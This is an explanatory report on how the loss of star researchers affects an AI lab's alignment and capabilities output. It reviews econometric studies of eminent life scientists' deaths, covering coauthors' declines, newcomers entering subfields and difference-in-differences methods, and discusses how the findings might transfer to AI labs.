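# Does losing star researchers change an AI lab's alignment and capabilities output?

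## The question and how the loss of a researcher is measured

A handful of companies, known as labs, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A few researchers in each lab set the direction of much of its work, and they change jobs often. Some resign to join a rival or start a company, some lose their posts in a dispute or reorganisation, and occasionally one dies. Economists have studied such losses in medical schools, university departments and industrial companies, where the records go back further.

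An AI lab might lose the co-lead of its flagship model or the head of its alignment team, which works on making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. A board member, or a grant-maker deciding whether to fund similar work elsewhere, may then have to judge what will change. The papers the researcher would have written at the lab are easier to estimate than the papers colleagues will now not write, the computer chips another team may get, and the projects someone else can finally start. Some of what follows a departure would also have happened without it.

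### Whom and what to count

In this report, a star is a researcher in the top few per cent of a field by citations, funding, prizes or patents, though the cut-off varies between studies. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied elite life scientists, who made up roughly 5% of the relevant labour market. Each met at least one of seven criteria, including heavy funding, heavy citation, patents, membership of the US National Academy of Sciences and early-career prizes. *Don't follow the leader* (2023), a study of physicists, included only the top 0.1% by h-index (the largest number h such that a person has h papers with at least h citations each). Citations are a poor guide inside companies that keep much of their work private, so at an AI lab a star is someone who led a major result or a major team.

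A collaborator is someone who had published with the star before the loss. An outsider had never worked with the star and had done little or no work in the star's subfield. A subfield is a narrow group of papers on closely related questions. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) built each subfield around a single paper, and a typical subfield held several dozen articles when the star died. A spillover is the part of a person's output that exists because of a colleague's ideas or help.

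Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same things more cheaply. Alignment research tries to make systems pursue what their developers intend, and checks whether they do. Safety work covers alignment research, testing, safeguards, risk reports and release decisions. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) also distinguishes forward alignment, which works through training and design, from backward alignment, which uses monitoring, adversarial testing and governance controls to limit the harm from an imperfectly aligned system. The distinction matters when a team leader leaves, because a lab could lose most of its forward alignment programme and still run all its monitors.

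Safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research. Making a model more truthful may also make it more useful, and *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls such side effects "capabilities externalities". *Safetywashing* (2024) points out that people often treat research from safety teams or famous safety researchers as safety-relevant by default. If a famous safety researcher leaves and the same project continues under a product manager, a count of safety papers could therefore fall even though the work hasn't changed.

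For capabilities research, the output includes models, their scores on standard tests, the cost of running them, and papers. Alignment research also produces papers, along with training methods and tests that a lab may or may not apply to its own models. Its success is harder to see. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) explains that capabilities work demonstrates what a system can do, while alignment work has to show what nobody can make the system do. A better model's improvement is visible in its test scores, but a missing safeguard may leave no trace until something goes wrong. Measures of safety work as a whole can also include risk reports, the safeguards in place on release day, and the staff and computing time that a programme receives. Staff and computing time are inputs, but they are worth recording because a cut in resources often becomes visible well before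 any fall in results.

Economists most often measure the loss of a researcher by counting papers, but this is a weak measure for AI labs. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind between January 2022 and July 2024, which is less than one per company per month. With so few papers, a change of two or three in a year could easily be chance. The count also leaves out unpublished research and work that companies shared in other forms. Labs also differ widely in how much they publish. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) credits Google DeepMind with 969 papers on generative AI, against 64 for OpenAI and 62 for Anthropic after adjusting for shared authorship. The same analysis found some evidence that public AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind.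 If a lab's paper count fell after a researcher left in 2023, the cause could therefore be that the lab was publishing less of its work, not that it had lost the researcher.

### Colleagues, organisation and field

A loss can show among the colleagues left behind, in the organisation, or across the whole field, and the three need not move together.

The effect on colleagues is measured by whether each remaining person does less work, or different work, than before. This count must exclude the star's own papers, because losing them would lower the total even if colleagues' output stayed the same. The effect on the whole organisation includes those papers, as well as the work of replacements and the effect of any colleagues who follow the star to the exit. A lab with plenty of money can hire enough people to return to its old total even if the original team never recovers.

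The field level covers everyone who works on the subject, regardless of employer. For example, *Whose Safety?* (2026) tracks the share of safety-focused research among 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. A researcher who moves between labs drops out of the first lab's figures but stays in a field-wide count like this one.

In a hypothetical case, a star who writes 12 papers a year moves from lab A to lab B. Without the star's help, the remaining researchers at A write 4 fewer papers a year, so A's annual output falls by 16. If the star keeps up the same pace at B and helps new colleagues write 3 more papers a year, B's output rises by 15. The field as a whole then loses one paper a year. If the star had died instead, the field would have lost all 16, at least until other people took up the work.

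For alignment research, counting the field's total output somewhat understates the loss. A method for detecting deception in a model does some good wherever its inventor works, provided the inventor publishes it. But somebody has to apply it to each lab's own models, often before release, when few people outside the lab have access. After losing a researcher, Lab A may release a system that nobody has checked properly, even if the field's total number of alignment papers stays the same.

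### Four ways a loss can work

The first possibility is that the team loses a skill that only the star had, such as keeping a very large training run stable. The damage would be immediate and fall on the people who had projects under way with the star. It should fade as the lab hires a replacement or someone learns the job. Collaborators who last worked with the star ten years ago should be barely affected.

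Losing a researcher's ideas affects output more slowly. Some researchers matter mainly for the questions they suggest and the mistakes they catch in other people's drafts. After they leave, colleagues can keep working for a while on the last ideas they got, so output should hold up at first and then fall. A new hire with the same technical skills will not restore it. The loss hurts those who work on the most similar questions, whether or not they sit in the same building.

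A senior scientist may also have authority over people and resources, and use it to win grants for former students or speak to a journal editor on their behalf. At an AI lab, the equivalent is a claim on chips and new posts, and sometimes the standing to delay a release. When someone with that authority leaves, the people who depended on it lose out at the next round of allocation, whatever their topic. This can take years at an American biomedical laboratory, since federal health grants typically run on a cycle of three to five years according to Azoulay and colleagues, whereas a company can reassign chips in an afternoon.

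When a researcher who controls resources dies or leaves, the resources remain. Azoulay and colleagues reason that if stars are only gatekeepers, their deaths move resources from one set of scientists to another and may do society little harm. That is plausible in medicine, where the money still funds medical research. It applies poorly to an alignment programme, because chips taken from an alignment team may well go to capabilities research, and that transfer would itself be harmful.

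The last mechanism works in the opposite direction, because losing a star can make room for others. Stars may deliberately keep competitors out through their influence over funding and publication. Outsiders may also avoid a subfield because someone so eminent works in it, even if the star does nothing to stop them. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin call this "Goliath's shadow". Either way, the gains go to people who were not close to the star, and they build up slowly because newcomers have to learn the subject before they can publish in it. Deliberate blocking implies that entry will follow the loss of stars who sat on funding panels or edited journals, whereas deterrence implies that the most eminent stars should leave the largest openings, whatever offices they held.

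A researcher's departure can make room inside a company for a different approach to the same problem. Management scholars distinguish exploitation, which builds on what an organisation already knows, from exploration, which searches areas new to it. The person who invented a lab's main method has good reasons to keep improving it, so the lab may explore more after that person leaves, though it may not find anything worthwhile.

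Several of these mechanisms can operate at once and offset each other in total output. A subfield may publish 50 papers a year both before and after a researcher's death, even though collaborators now publish ten fewer and outsiders ten more. The useful evidence is therefore nearly always about whose output rose, whose fell and when.

### What would have happened anyway

Comparing output before and after a researcher leaves is a poor measure of the loss, because output would have changed anyway. Scientists slow down with age, and interest in topics fades. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin plotted publishing in the subfields of stars who died and in similar subfields whose stars lived, and in both groups activity rose to a peak and then declined. A simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed the whole decline to the death. At a fast-growing AI lab, the comparison would probably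 understate the loss instead. If the research staff doubles in the year after a departure, total output can rise even though the departure did harm.

Difference-in-differences deals with this by comparing two changes, one among people who suffered a loss and one among similar people who did not. It is an old idea. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, date it to the 1840s and describe it as the most common research design for estimating causal effects in the social sciences. The numbers in this example are invented:

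| | Papers a year before | Papers a year after | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues of the star who was lost | 10 | 9 | 0.90 |
| Comparable colleagues of a star who stayed | 10 | 9.8 | 0.98 |

The affected colleagues' output fell by 10%. Output also fell by 2% among comparable people who had no such loss, so the affected group's output would presumably have fallen by 2% without the loss. The effect of the loss is therefore 0.90/0.98 − 1, or about −8%.

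The textbook version subtracts instead of dividing: (9 − 10) − (9.8 − 10) = −0.8 papers a year. Here the two methods agree, because 0.8 is about 8% of 9.8. They differ when the groups start from different levels. If the comparison group had gone from 20 papers to 19.6, the ratio would still be 0.98 and the effect still −8%, but subtraction would give −0.6 papers. The studies of scientists' deaths use proportions. They estimate a coefficient b and convert it into a percentage with the formula 100 × (eᵇ − 1), so a b of about −0.085 means an effect of −8%.

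The answer depends on the assumption that, without the loss, both groups would have changed by the same amount or, if the comparison uses ratios, by the same proportion. Economists call this parallel trends. The groups may start from different levels. Researchers usually check whether the groups moved together in earlier years. The check is worth making, but Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) warn in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* that it often lacks the statistical power to detect a divergence that matters.

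The method also requires that nobody reacts before the loss. Suppose the affected colleagues used to write 11 papers a year, but slipped to 10 in the final year because they could see that their leader was about to leave. Measured from 11, the effect is about −17%, so the calculation above misses half of it. The loss must also leave the comparison group unaffected. If the star joins the comparison group's lab and raises its output to 10.5 papers, the estimate becomes 0.90/1.05 − 1, or −14%, even though the colleagues left behind write as many papers as they did when the estimate was −8%.

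Sudden deaths come close to meeting all these conditions. A researcher may resign because a research programme is faltering, but a heart attack does not happen for that reason. A sudden death also leaves no time to prepare, whereas a star with a long illness might have chosen successors, as part of what Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin call "intellectual estate planning". And a researcher who dies cannot join a competitor. For these reasons, economists have studied what happens after scientists die, following coauthors in one study and whole subfields in another. These same differences mean that their findings may not carry over neatly to people who resign.

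Another problem is that there are so few AI labs. Roth and colleagues note that the standard ways of calculating uncertainty assume many separate groups both with and without the loss, and can perform poorly when only a few groups have suffered it. Five hundred researchers who lose the same chief scientist on the same day are, for this purpose, much closer to one observation than to five hundred. Other changes usually happen to them at the same time, and their effects get mixed up with those of the loss. In *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, Stan (2026) reported in July that Johannes Heidecke was leaving OpenAI just as the company merged its safety and research organisations under a new vice-president. If safety work there speeds up or slows down afterwards, the departure and the merger are both possible causes, and there is no otherwise identical lab that went through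 only one of them to compare it with.

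## Coauthors of 112 life scientists who died suddenly

Azoulay and colleagues (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2010) followed the coauthors of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly. The coauthors' output fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. Two later studies used the same approach to examine which stars' deaths cause the largest declines and which coauthors are most affected.

### The stars, their coauthors and the comparison group

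Azoulay and colleagues started with 10,349 elite life scientists and kept the 248 who died between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger, while still active in research. Obituaries usually gave the cause of death. Colleagues could have anticipated 136 of the deaths, most of them from cancer. The other 112 scientists died suddenly, from causes such as heart attacks, plane crashes and diving accidents. On average, these 112 were 57 years old, had published about 140 papers and had won roughly $11 million in grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research.

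To find the coauthors, the team wrote software that matched the names on the stars' papers with a roster of 230,000 faculty members at US medical schools. They dropped any name that could belong to more than one person. This gave 5,267 coauthors, an average of 47 per star.

Most of the coauthors were not close colleagues of the star. On average, a coauthor had written fewer than three papers with the star, the last of them nine years before the death, and only about 12% worked at the same institution. Many ran their own laboratories. Their ties to the star were much looser than those within the company teams in the studies of inventors' deaths.

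Azoulay and colleagues matched 5,064 of the 5,267 coauthors with similar coauthors of elite scientists who lived. Each match had earned a degree at about the same time, published about as much, and worked with a similarly cited star about as often and as recently. The two groups' output followed the same path before the deaths, partly because they were matched on past output.

The outcome is the number of papers a coauthor published in a year, weighted by each journal's impact factor, which is the average number of citations to a recent article in that journal. A paper in a journal with an impact factor of 10 counts as much as five papers in a journal with a factor of 2. This is a crude measure of quality, because a dull paper counts as much as any other paper in the same journal.

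### How much output fell, and when

The main estimates compare each coauthor's output before and after the star's death, adjusting for calendar year and career stage. Without the matched controls, the comparison group is coauthors whose stars died in other years.

| Papers counted | Matched controls | Coefficient | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | No | −0.092 | −8.8% |
| All | Yes | −0.086 | −8.2% |
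| Only those written without the star | No | −0.057 | −5.5% |
| Only those written without the star | Yes | −0.054 | −5.3% |

In the first row, for example, e to the power −0.092 is 0.912, which is a fall of 8.8%.

The last row is the best measure of spillovers because it counts only work that the star did not coauthor. The 5.3% estimate is imprecise, since its standard error implies a 95% range from a fall of less than 1% to one of nearly 10%. Still, a loss of about 5% across 47 people equals the yearly output of two and a half average coauthors.

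For coauthors who were themselves in the elite pool, Azoulay and colleagues could count citations to individual articles. These coauthors published about 7% fewer papers with above-median citations and 15% fewer in the top 1%, so the missing papers were not especially minor.

The decline became statistically significant only three to four years after the star's death and kept growing, with no sign of recovery in the 15 years plotted. Grief, or the loss of a skill that somebody else could learn, would presumably do its damage early and then ease, so the delay counts against both explanations. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that coauthors needed a few years to use up the last ideas they had got from the star. But coauthors who had relied on the star's help to win NIH grants would have run into trouble at about the same time, as those grants ran out, so the delay doesn't settle whether the star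 had mattered for ideas or for money.

Two checks support the basic result. When the team gave the control scientists made-up dates for the loss of a star, the estimated effect was almost exactly zero. When they dropped anyone in either group who was within two coauthorship links of the other group, the estimated effect grew slightly, from −0.086 to −0.096. The deaths may have slightly hurt some of the controls too, in which case the main estimate is somewhat too small.

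The 136 star deaths that colleagues could have anticipated had a weaker effect. Coauthors' total output fell by 3.7%, a drop only marginally distinguishable from zero, and their output without the star did not fall. There were also faint signs that the decline began before the death. Azoulay and colleagues infer that coauthors, and quite possibly the stars themselves, adjusted in advance. That seems a reasonable guess, but the estimates for sudden and expected deaths are both imprecise enough that the difference between them could be due to chance.

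The decline varied widely among coauthors. It was 15.3% for those with no other elite collaborator, who made up a little over a quarter of the sample. It was largest for people early in their careers and indistinguishable from zero for those who had held their highest degree for more than 25 years. The most decorated coauthors, such as members of the National Academy of Sciences, had almost no decline. Whether a coauthor had their own NIH grant made no detectable difference.

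### Skills, influence or ideas

To find out why output fell, Azoulay and colleagues checked whether it fell more for some groups of coauthors than for others. In the table below, the first number is the coefficient for coauthors outside the group, and the second is the additional effect for those inside it. As a rule of thumb, an effect smaller than twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

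| Group | Coefficient outside the group | Further effect in the group | Standard error of the further effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 9 papers with the star | −0.076 | −0.044 | 0.041 |
| 10 or more papers with the star | −0.076 | −0.026 | 0.068 |
| Joint paper in the last three years | −0.087 | −0.022 | 0.038 |
| Star sat on an NIH review panel | −0.105 | +0.042 | 0.064 |
| Former trainee of the star | −0.086 | +0.056 | 0.069 |
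| Same institution as the star | −0.092 | +0.042 | 0.043 |
| Top quarter for overlap of topics | −0.067 | −0.115 | 0.059 |
| Star in top quarter for citations | −0.034 | −0.082 | 0.047 |
| Star in top quarter for NIH funding | −0.070 | −0.026 | 0.050 |

The losses don't seem to come from a missing skill, which should have hurt people with projects under way the most. Close and recent collaborators lost slightly more than others, but the differences are well within chance, and people who had written only one or two papers with the star lost about 7% of their output. The closest collaborators seem to have written about 6% more papers without the star than before, perhaps because they found new partners, though this estimate is also imprecise.

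The evidence on influence is limited. Coauthors did not lose more when the star had sat on an NIH review panel or had collaborators who did. Former trainees, whom a mentor might be expected to look after, did no worse than other coauthors. However, only 4.5% of the stars, about five of the 112, had served on a panel in their last five years, so comparing their coauthors with the rest can't rule out much. Azoulay and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not test for influence over journal editors.

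Sharing a workplace made no detectable difference. The authors warn against concluding that being in the same building doesn't matter, because their estimate combines several effects. Nearby colleagues may lose both the star's ideas and the star's protection in the competition for laboratory space. The institution may also try to make up for the death with money or a new appointment, which could hide a real loss.

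Topic overlap mattered more. Librarians tag biomedical papers with standard subject terms, and Azoulay and colleagues measured what share of a coauthor's terms also appeared on the star's papers, leaving out the papers they wrote together. The measure picks up similar work even between people who don't get along. Their example is Roger Guillemin and Andrew Schally, bitter rivals who shared a Nobel Prize in 1977. In the five years to 1977, 147 of the 220 terms on Guillemin's papers (67%) also appeared on Schally's.

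Coauthors outside the top quarter for topic overlap had a coefficient of −0.067, a loss of 6.5%. Those in the top quarter had an additional −0.115, for a total of −0.182, or a loss of 16.6%. The 12.2% given in the article's text is the additional loss for this group, not the total, and it was calculated without the minus sign, as e^0.115 − 1. With the minus sign, the additional loss is 10.9%.

Working on similar topics may not be enough for a star's death to reduce a coauthor's output if the two had no personal contact. In the life sciences, the first author usually does most of the work and the last author runs the laboratory, so two people in the middle of a long list may barely know each other. Coauthors linked to the star only in this way showed no net loss.

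Like the topic results, the stars' own records suggest that coauthors lost a source of ideas. Coauthors of heavily cited stars lost about 11% of their output, against 3% for coauthors of other stars, while the size of the star's grants made little difference. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the loss was mainly one of ideas and call their case "circumstantial", which is about right. A loss of ideas fits the delay, the overlap of topics and the role of citations better than the alternatives do. But the two results that favour it most directly are both borderline, and the tests of the stars' influence are too imprecise to rule influence out.

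### Helpful stars and merely productive ones

All the stars in that study qualified through their own achievements. Oettl (2012), in *Reconceptualizing Stars*, also measured how often other scientists thanked a person in print, using the acknowledgments in 50,541 articles from *The Journal of Immunology*. Immunologists counted as helpful once they reached the top 20% for acknowledgments in any one year, which took three mentions in 1995. To count as productive, they had to reach the top 5% both for citations and for papers weighted by journal impact.

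Of the 149 immunologists who died, 35 were both productive and helpful, 17 were only productive (Oettl's "lone wolves"), 28 were helpful but not unusually productive ("mavens"), and 69 were neither. Oettl tracked the impact-weighted papers that their coauthors wrote without them, using coauthors of those 69 as the baseline. Relative to that baseline, output fell by 16% after the death of someone both productive and helpful, and by 14% after the death of a maven. The deaths of lone wolves made no detectable difference, even though lone wolves had written about twice as many papers as mavens.

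Oettl concludes that helpful stars raise the quality of their coauthors' work and not the quantity. Coauthors did publish about 12% fewer papers after the death of someone who was neither productive nor helpful, but the drop was not statistically different for the other three types. Only the deaths of helpful people were followed by a further fall in the impact of coauthors' work. Relative to the baseline group, citations to coauthors' later papers fell by 22% when the deceased had been both productive and helpful and by 27% for mavens.

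The effect also depended on the kind of help the scientist had given. Coauthors' weighted output fell by about 15% after they lost someone whom colleagues thanked for suggestions and criticism, and by 10% after they lost someone who had supplied materials such as antibodies. Losing someone who had given technical assistance had no clear effect. This fits the view that ideas are harder to replace than supplies or routine laboratory work. Scientists could also thank powerful people to flatter them, but the results barely changed when Oettl left out everyone who had served on the journal's editorial board.

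The difference between mavens and lone wolves is probably less certain than Oettl's standard errors imply. Oettl calculated them as if coauthors of the same immunologist were separate cases, although one death affected them all. Azoulay and colleagues instead grouped coauthors by star. With only 17 lone wolves, a few unusual people could change the result. Oettl also could not reliably separate sudden deaths from expected ones, which may make the losses look smaller than they were.

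### Coauthors in near and distant fields

*Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity* (Si and Wang, manuscript dated July 2026) revisits the question of topics with newer data. Wei Si (ShanghaiTech University) and Qi Wang (KTH Royal Institute of Technology and the bank Nordea) identified 63 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly between 1995 and 2008, and 9,263 star-coauthor pairs.

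Their measure of cognitive distance depends on the journals in which two people publish. Two journals are close if they cite the same other journals in similar proportions. The distance between two researchers is the average over every combination of their papers, excluding joint ones, and runs from 0 to 1. Si and Wang compared the closest 40% of coauthors and the most distant 15% with those in between:

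| Outcome | Close coauthors | Distant coauthors |
|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | −11.1% | −13.5% |
| Papers weighted by journal impact | −18.3% | −3.5% (not significant) |
| Papers in the most-cited half | −13.3% | −9.8% |
| Papers in the most-cited 15% | −10.6% | −3.9% (not significant) |

The people in between lost the same stars, and their own output did not clearly change. The study has no group whose stars lived, so its percentages can't be compared directly with the 8.2% that Azoulay and colleagues found.

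Coauthors at both ends of the scale therefore published fewer papers, but the drop in high-impact work was mainly among those close to the star's field. Si and Wang suggest that close coauthors had depended on the star's ideas, and distant ones on expertise that they could not easily find elsewhere. A statistician who works with a single cancer biologist, for instance, might struggle to find another.

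The finding for close coauthors is better supported than the one for distant coauthors. It agrees with Azoulay and colleagues' finding about shared topics, which used different deaths and a different measure. The loss among distant coauthors is less certain because Si and Wang chose their three groups after looking at a plot of the results, although they report that other cut-offs gave similar answers. A formal test also did not establish that losses are larger among close and distant coauthors than among those in between. When Si and Wang followed the distant group by itself, its output ten years later was not detectably lower.

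They also offer a possible reason why sharing a workplace seemed not to matter in the earlier study. Among pairs at the same institution, coauthors in distant fields lost far more than those at middle distance, by roughly 28 to 37% depending on the outcome. Coauthors in close fields showed no clear loss. Si and Wang suggest that colleagues in close fields had been competing with the star for laboratory space, students and internal grants, and that the death freed some of these. If that is right, losses and gains inside one institution could cancel out in an average. But only about a tenth of the pairs shared an institution, and most of the study's other comparisons between subgroups showed no significant difference, so this is more a hypothesis than a finding.

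### Trainees, past benefits and people outside the network

The people most dependent on a star may be missing from these figures. The medical-school roster that Azoulay and colleagues used lists only faculty members, so it includes former students only if they later got faculty jobs. Si and Wang left out anyone who had never published without the star, to exclude graduate students. A doctoral student who gave up science after a supervisor's death would appear in neither sample, even though that student could have lost more than any professor in them.

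The estimates also capture only the help that stopped when the star died. Someone who learned a technique from the star in 1985 still knew it after the star died in 1995, so in this respect the estimates understate the star's contribution. Azoulay and colleagues say they can think of no experiment, natural or otherwise, that would measure the benefits a field received while the star was alive. There were drawbacks in those years too, such as the time stars spent mentoring instead of doing their own research.

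Finally, all three studies follow people who had published with the person who died, so they can't show what happened to scientists who had only read the star's papers, or who had avoided the subject because of the star. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that as one circle of researchers shrinks after a death, another may slowly grow to replace it. They could not test this with their data, but a later study of 452 deaths looked for such newcomers.

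## New entrants after the deaths of 452 life scientists

The physicist Max Planck wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth gains acceptance because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. People usually shorten this to "science advances one funeral at a time", and sociologists of science call it Planck's principle. If Planck was right, a leading scientist's death should help people who never worked with that scientist, even though it hurts the scientist's coauthors.

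In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay and colleagues studied what happened in the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists after they died. The number of papers by the stars' collaborators fell by about a fifth, while the number by everyone else rose by almost 9%. Most of the extra papers came from outsiders, and an unusually large number of those papers became highly cited. It is less clear why the outsiders had stayed away, or whether science as a whole gained.

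Planck was writing about revolutions such as quantum physics, but the evidence from revolutions mostly contradicts him. Older geologists accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones, and age made little difference to who accepted evolution after Darwin. Azoulay and colleagues studied what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called normal science, the everyday work of filling in the details of an accepted theory. They reasoned that individual scientists may have more influence in normal science, because it seldom produces a discovery striking enough to force everyone to change their mind.

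### Drawing the subfields and finding comparisons

The 452 stars died between 1975 and 2003, while they were still publishing or holding grants. Their median age was 61. About half (229) died after a long illness and 185 died suddenly, whereas the study of coauthors covered only sudden deaths (112).

The team defined each star's subfields without using citations or collaborations, because a death might change both. They started with every paper from the star's last five years that listed the star last, as head of the laboratory. For each one, they ran the "related articles" function of PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers. The function compares papers' titles, abstracts and standard subject terms. The papers it returned for each of the star's papers, some older and some newer, made up one subfield.

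For example, the yeast biologist Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, was the last author of 12 papers in the five years before his death. One of them, published in *Science* in 1998, was about how budding yeast forms spores. PubMed returned 72 papers related to it, and only eight of those had an author who had worked with Herskowitz.

The 452 stars had 3,076 subfields. A subfield contained 76 papers on average when its star died. The subfields are so narrow that half of all pairs of subfields belonging to the same star shared no papers.

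For comparison, Azoulay and colleagues looked for a paper in the same journal and year whose last author was a star who lived. The two stars had to be at a similar career stage, and the two papers had to have similar numbers of authors and citations. One match for the yeast paper was a study of hepatitis C from the laboratory of the biophysicist Alan Perelson. The matching produced 31,142 control subfields. The team did not match on the size or growth of the subfields, yet the controls held 77 papers on average and had followed a path similar to that of the deceased stars' subfields up to the deaths. This supports the comparison better than the similar paths in the study of coauthors, which came partly from matching on past output.

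The counts leave out the star's own papers. A paper is credited to collaborators if any of its authors had ever published with the star. All other papers are credited to non-collaborators, who include outsiders and the star's existing competitors. But the team could identify only people who held posts at US medical schools or had NIH grants, so some foreign and industrial collaborators must have been counted as non-collaborators. If they also published less after the star's death, the true rise in papers by people with no tie to the star is larger than the estimate.

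### Losses among collaborators and gains among others

The method is difference-in-differences, with the same conversion from coefficients to percentages as in the study of coauthors. Azoulay and colleagues estimated the change in papers and in the number of NIH grants behind them:

| Group | Coefficient for papers | Change in papers | Change in NIH grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborators | −0.232 | −20.7% | −23.3% |
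| Non-collaborators | +0.082 | +8.6% | +11.6% |
| Everyone | +0.051 | +5.2% | +4.7% |

Based on the standard errors, the 95% confidence interval for the rise in non-collaborators' papers is roughly 3 to 15%. For the subfields' total papers, the interval is from slightly below zero to about 11%, so the subfields may not have grown.

Collaborators' output fell by a larger percentage than other researchers' output rose, but collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers. In a subfield with 100 papers, collaborators would publish about 2.3 fewer (20.7% of 11) and other researchers about 7.7 more (8.6% of 89). The net gain of 5.4 papers, or 5.4%, is close to the separate estimate of 5.2% for total output.

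These percentages are average differences from the control subfields over all the years after the death. Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* (2019) wrongly presents them as annual growth rates. Newcomers did not necessarily write more papers than non-collaborators had written before the death. Activity was already declining in both sets of subfields by then, partly because PubMed tends to match papers published around the same time. Non-collaborators' activity declined more slowly in the subfields where the star had died.

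The gap opened slowly and kept widening. After five years, the non-collaborators' gain fully offset the collaborators' loss. The slow start fits the idea that the deaths drew people in from elsewhere.

The size of the gain depends a good deal on the method. In the appendices to a 2018 version, Azoulay and colleagues repeated the estimate with only one control for each affected subfield, and the rise among non-collaborators shrank to 5%, which could be chance. When they instead merged all of a star's subfields into one, the rise grew to 28%. The estimates are all positive, but the exact figure of 8.6% is not very reliable.

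It is more troubling that the evidence that a star's death raises the *number* of papers by non-collaborators comes mainly from deaths that people could have anticipated, since sudden deaths are the cleaner experiment. Non-collaborators' papers rose by 13.7% after anticipated deaths, but by only 2.6% after sudden deaths, which is indistinguishable from zero. One might have expected the opposite, since a star who had time to choose successors should leave less room for outsiders. The difference between the two estimates could be due to chance.

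The evidence on highly cited papers is stronger. The number of papers in the top 1% by citations rose by about 40% after anticipated deaths and 36% after sudden ones. After sudden deaths, non-collaborators seem to have written about as many papers as they otherwise would have, with more near the top of the citation ranking and fewer near the bottom.

### What the newcomers wrote

The same pattern appears when all the deaths are taken together. Azoulay and colleagues ranked each paper by its long-run citations against all biomedical papers from the same year:

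| Rank by citations | Change in non-collaborators' papers |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −2.8% (not significant) |
| Second quarter | +0.8% (not significant) |
| Third quarter | +3.1% (not significant) |
| Top 25% to top 5% | +13.3% |
| Top 5% to top 1% | +26.1% |
| Top 1% | +37.7% |

The last percentage applies to a small base. Non-collaborators had published an average of about 1.3 papers in the top 1% over a subfield's whole history before the death. A typical subfield therefore gained a fraction of one such paper, though the total gain across 3,076 subfields was substantial.

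The newcomers mostly worked on the subfield's central questions. The number of papers whose content closely resembled the star's original paper rose by 9.5%, while the change in more distant papers was small and could be due to chance. But the newcomers drew on different literature. The number of papers that cited nothing from the subfield rose by 13.7%, while the number that cited at least some of it did not rise. Because a subfield holds only a few dozen papers, someone can cite none of them and still know the wider literature well. The growth was confined to papers with relatively recent references.

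The number of papers citing none of the star's work rose by 16.4%, and the number citing it rose by 8.1%, so the newcomers had not entirely abandoned the star's ideas. Azoulay told Undark that the team does not really know whether newcomers were turning against the star.

A "disruption" index provides an indirect test. It records whether later papers that cite a given paper also cite that paper's sources. If they don't, the paper has presumably displaced those sources. Growth was concentrated among papers with middling scores, at around 13 to 17%, and was about zero among the most disruptive 5%. Azoulay and colleagues write of many "small r" revolutions, in which new ideas appear without pushing out the old ones.

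The team calculated what share of each author's earlier output had been in the star's subfields. Where an article had several identifiable authors, they used the one with the highest share. In the 2018 appendices, papers by established scientists with no earlier work in the subfields rose by 12%, and papers by those with a little (up to about 6% of their output) rose by 10%. Papers by people who had done more, including the star's rivals, did not increase. The newcomers weren't beginners, since only about 1% of the papers in these subfields were their author's first publication of any kind.

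### Why outsiders had stayed away

If outsiders had good ideas for these subfields, something must have kept them from acting sooner. Stars' power over grants and journals does not seem to explain the delay. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 stars sat on an NIH review panel and only three edited a journal, and leaving those few out hardly changes the results. The count of panel members may be too low, since the study of coauthors found about five among only 112 stars. But even that rate would mean only about 20 among the 452, which is too few to explain the average effect.

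This rules out formal office as the main barrier, but a star can also influence publication as a reviewer, and the team had no data on reviewing. *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (Kang, Danziger and colleagues, 2023) describes an extreme case. Piero Anversa, a prominent researcher on regenerating heart muscle, reviewed hundreds of papers for the journal *Circulation Research*, more than anyone else at the time. Other laboratories could not reproduce his group's findings, and journals eventually retracted more than 30 related papers. Few stars can have had that much influence, but a count of panel members and editors would miss some of the influence that stars have as reviewers.

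Azoulay and colleagues favour the "Goliath's shadow" explanation, in which a star's eminence is enough to put outsiders off. Their evidence is that non-collaborators' papers rose more after the deaths of the most accomplished stars:

| Measure of the star's eminence | Rise for stars below the median | Rise for stars above the median |
|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | 6.1% | 12.3% |
| Citations | 3.7% | 13.3% |
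| NIH funding | 1.4% | 17.6% |
| Share of the subfield's papers | 6.5% | 13.1% |

A plausible reason is that outsiders have other things they could work on. Kevin Zollman, a philosopher of science at Carnegie Mellon University, told Undark that scientists usually have far more ideas than time, and may ask whether a controversial one would take too much effort to get noticed. *Scientific progress one funeral at a time* (2019), an article by the American Economic Association, attributes the effect more to the star's community than to the star. Researchers in a star's field are more likely to agree on which questions to ask and how to study them, so a newcomer with another approach expects a poor reception and may stay out even if nobody turns them away.

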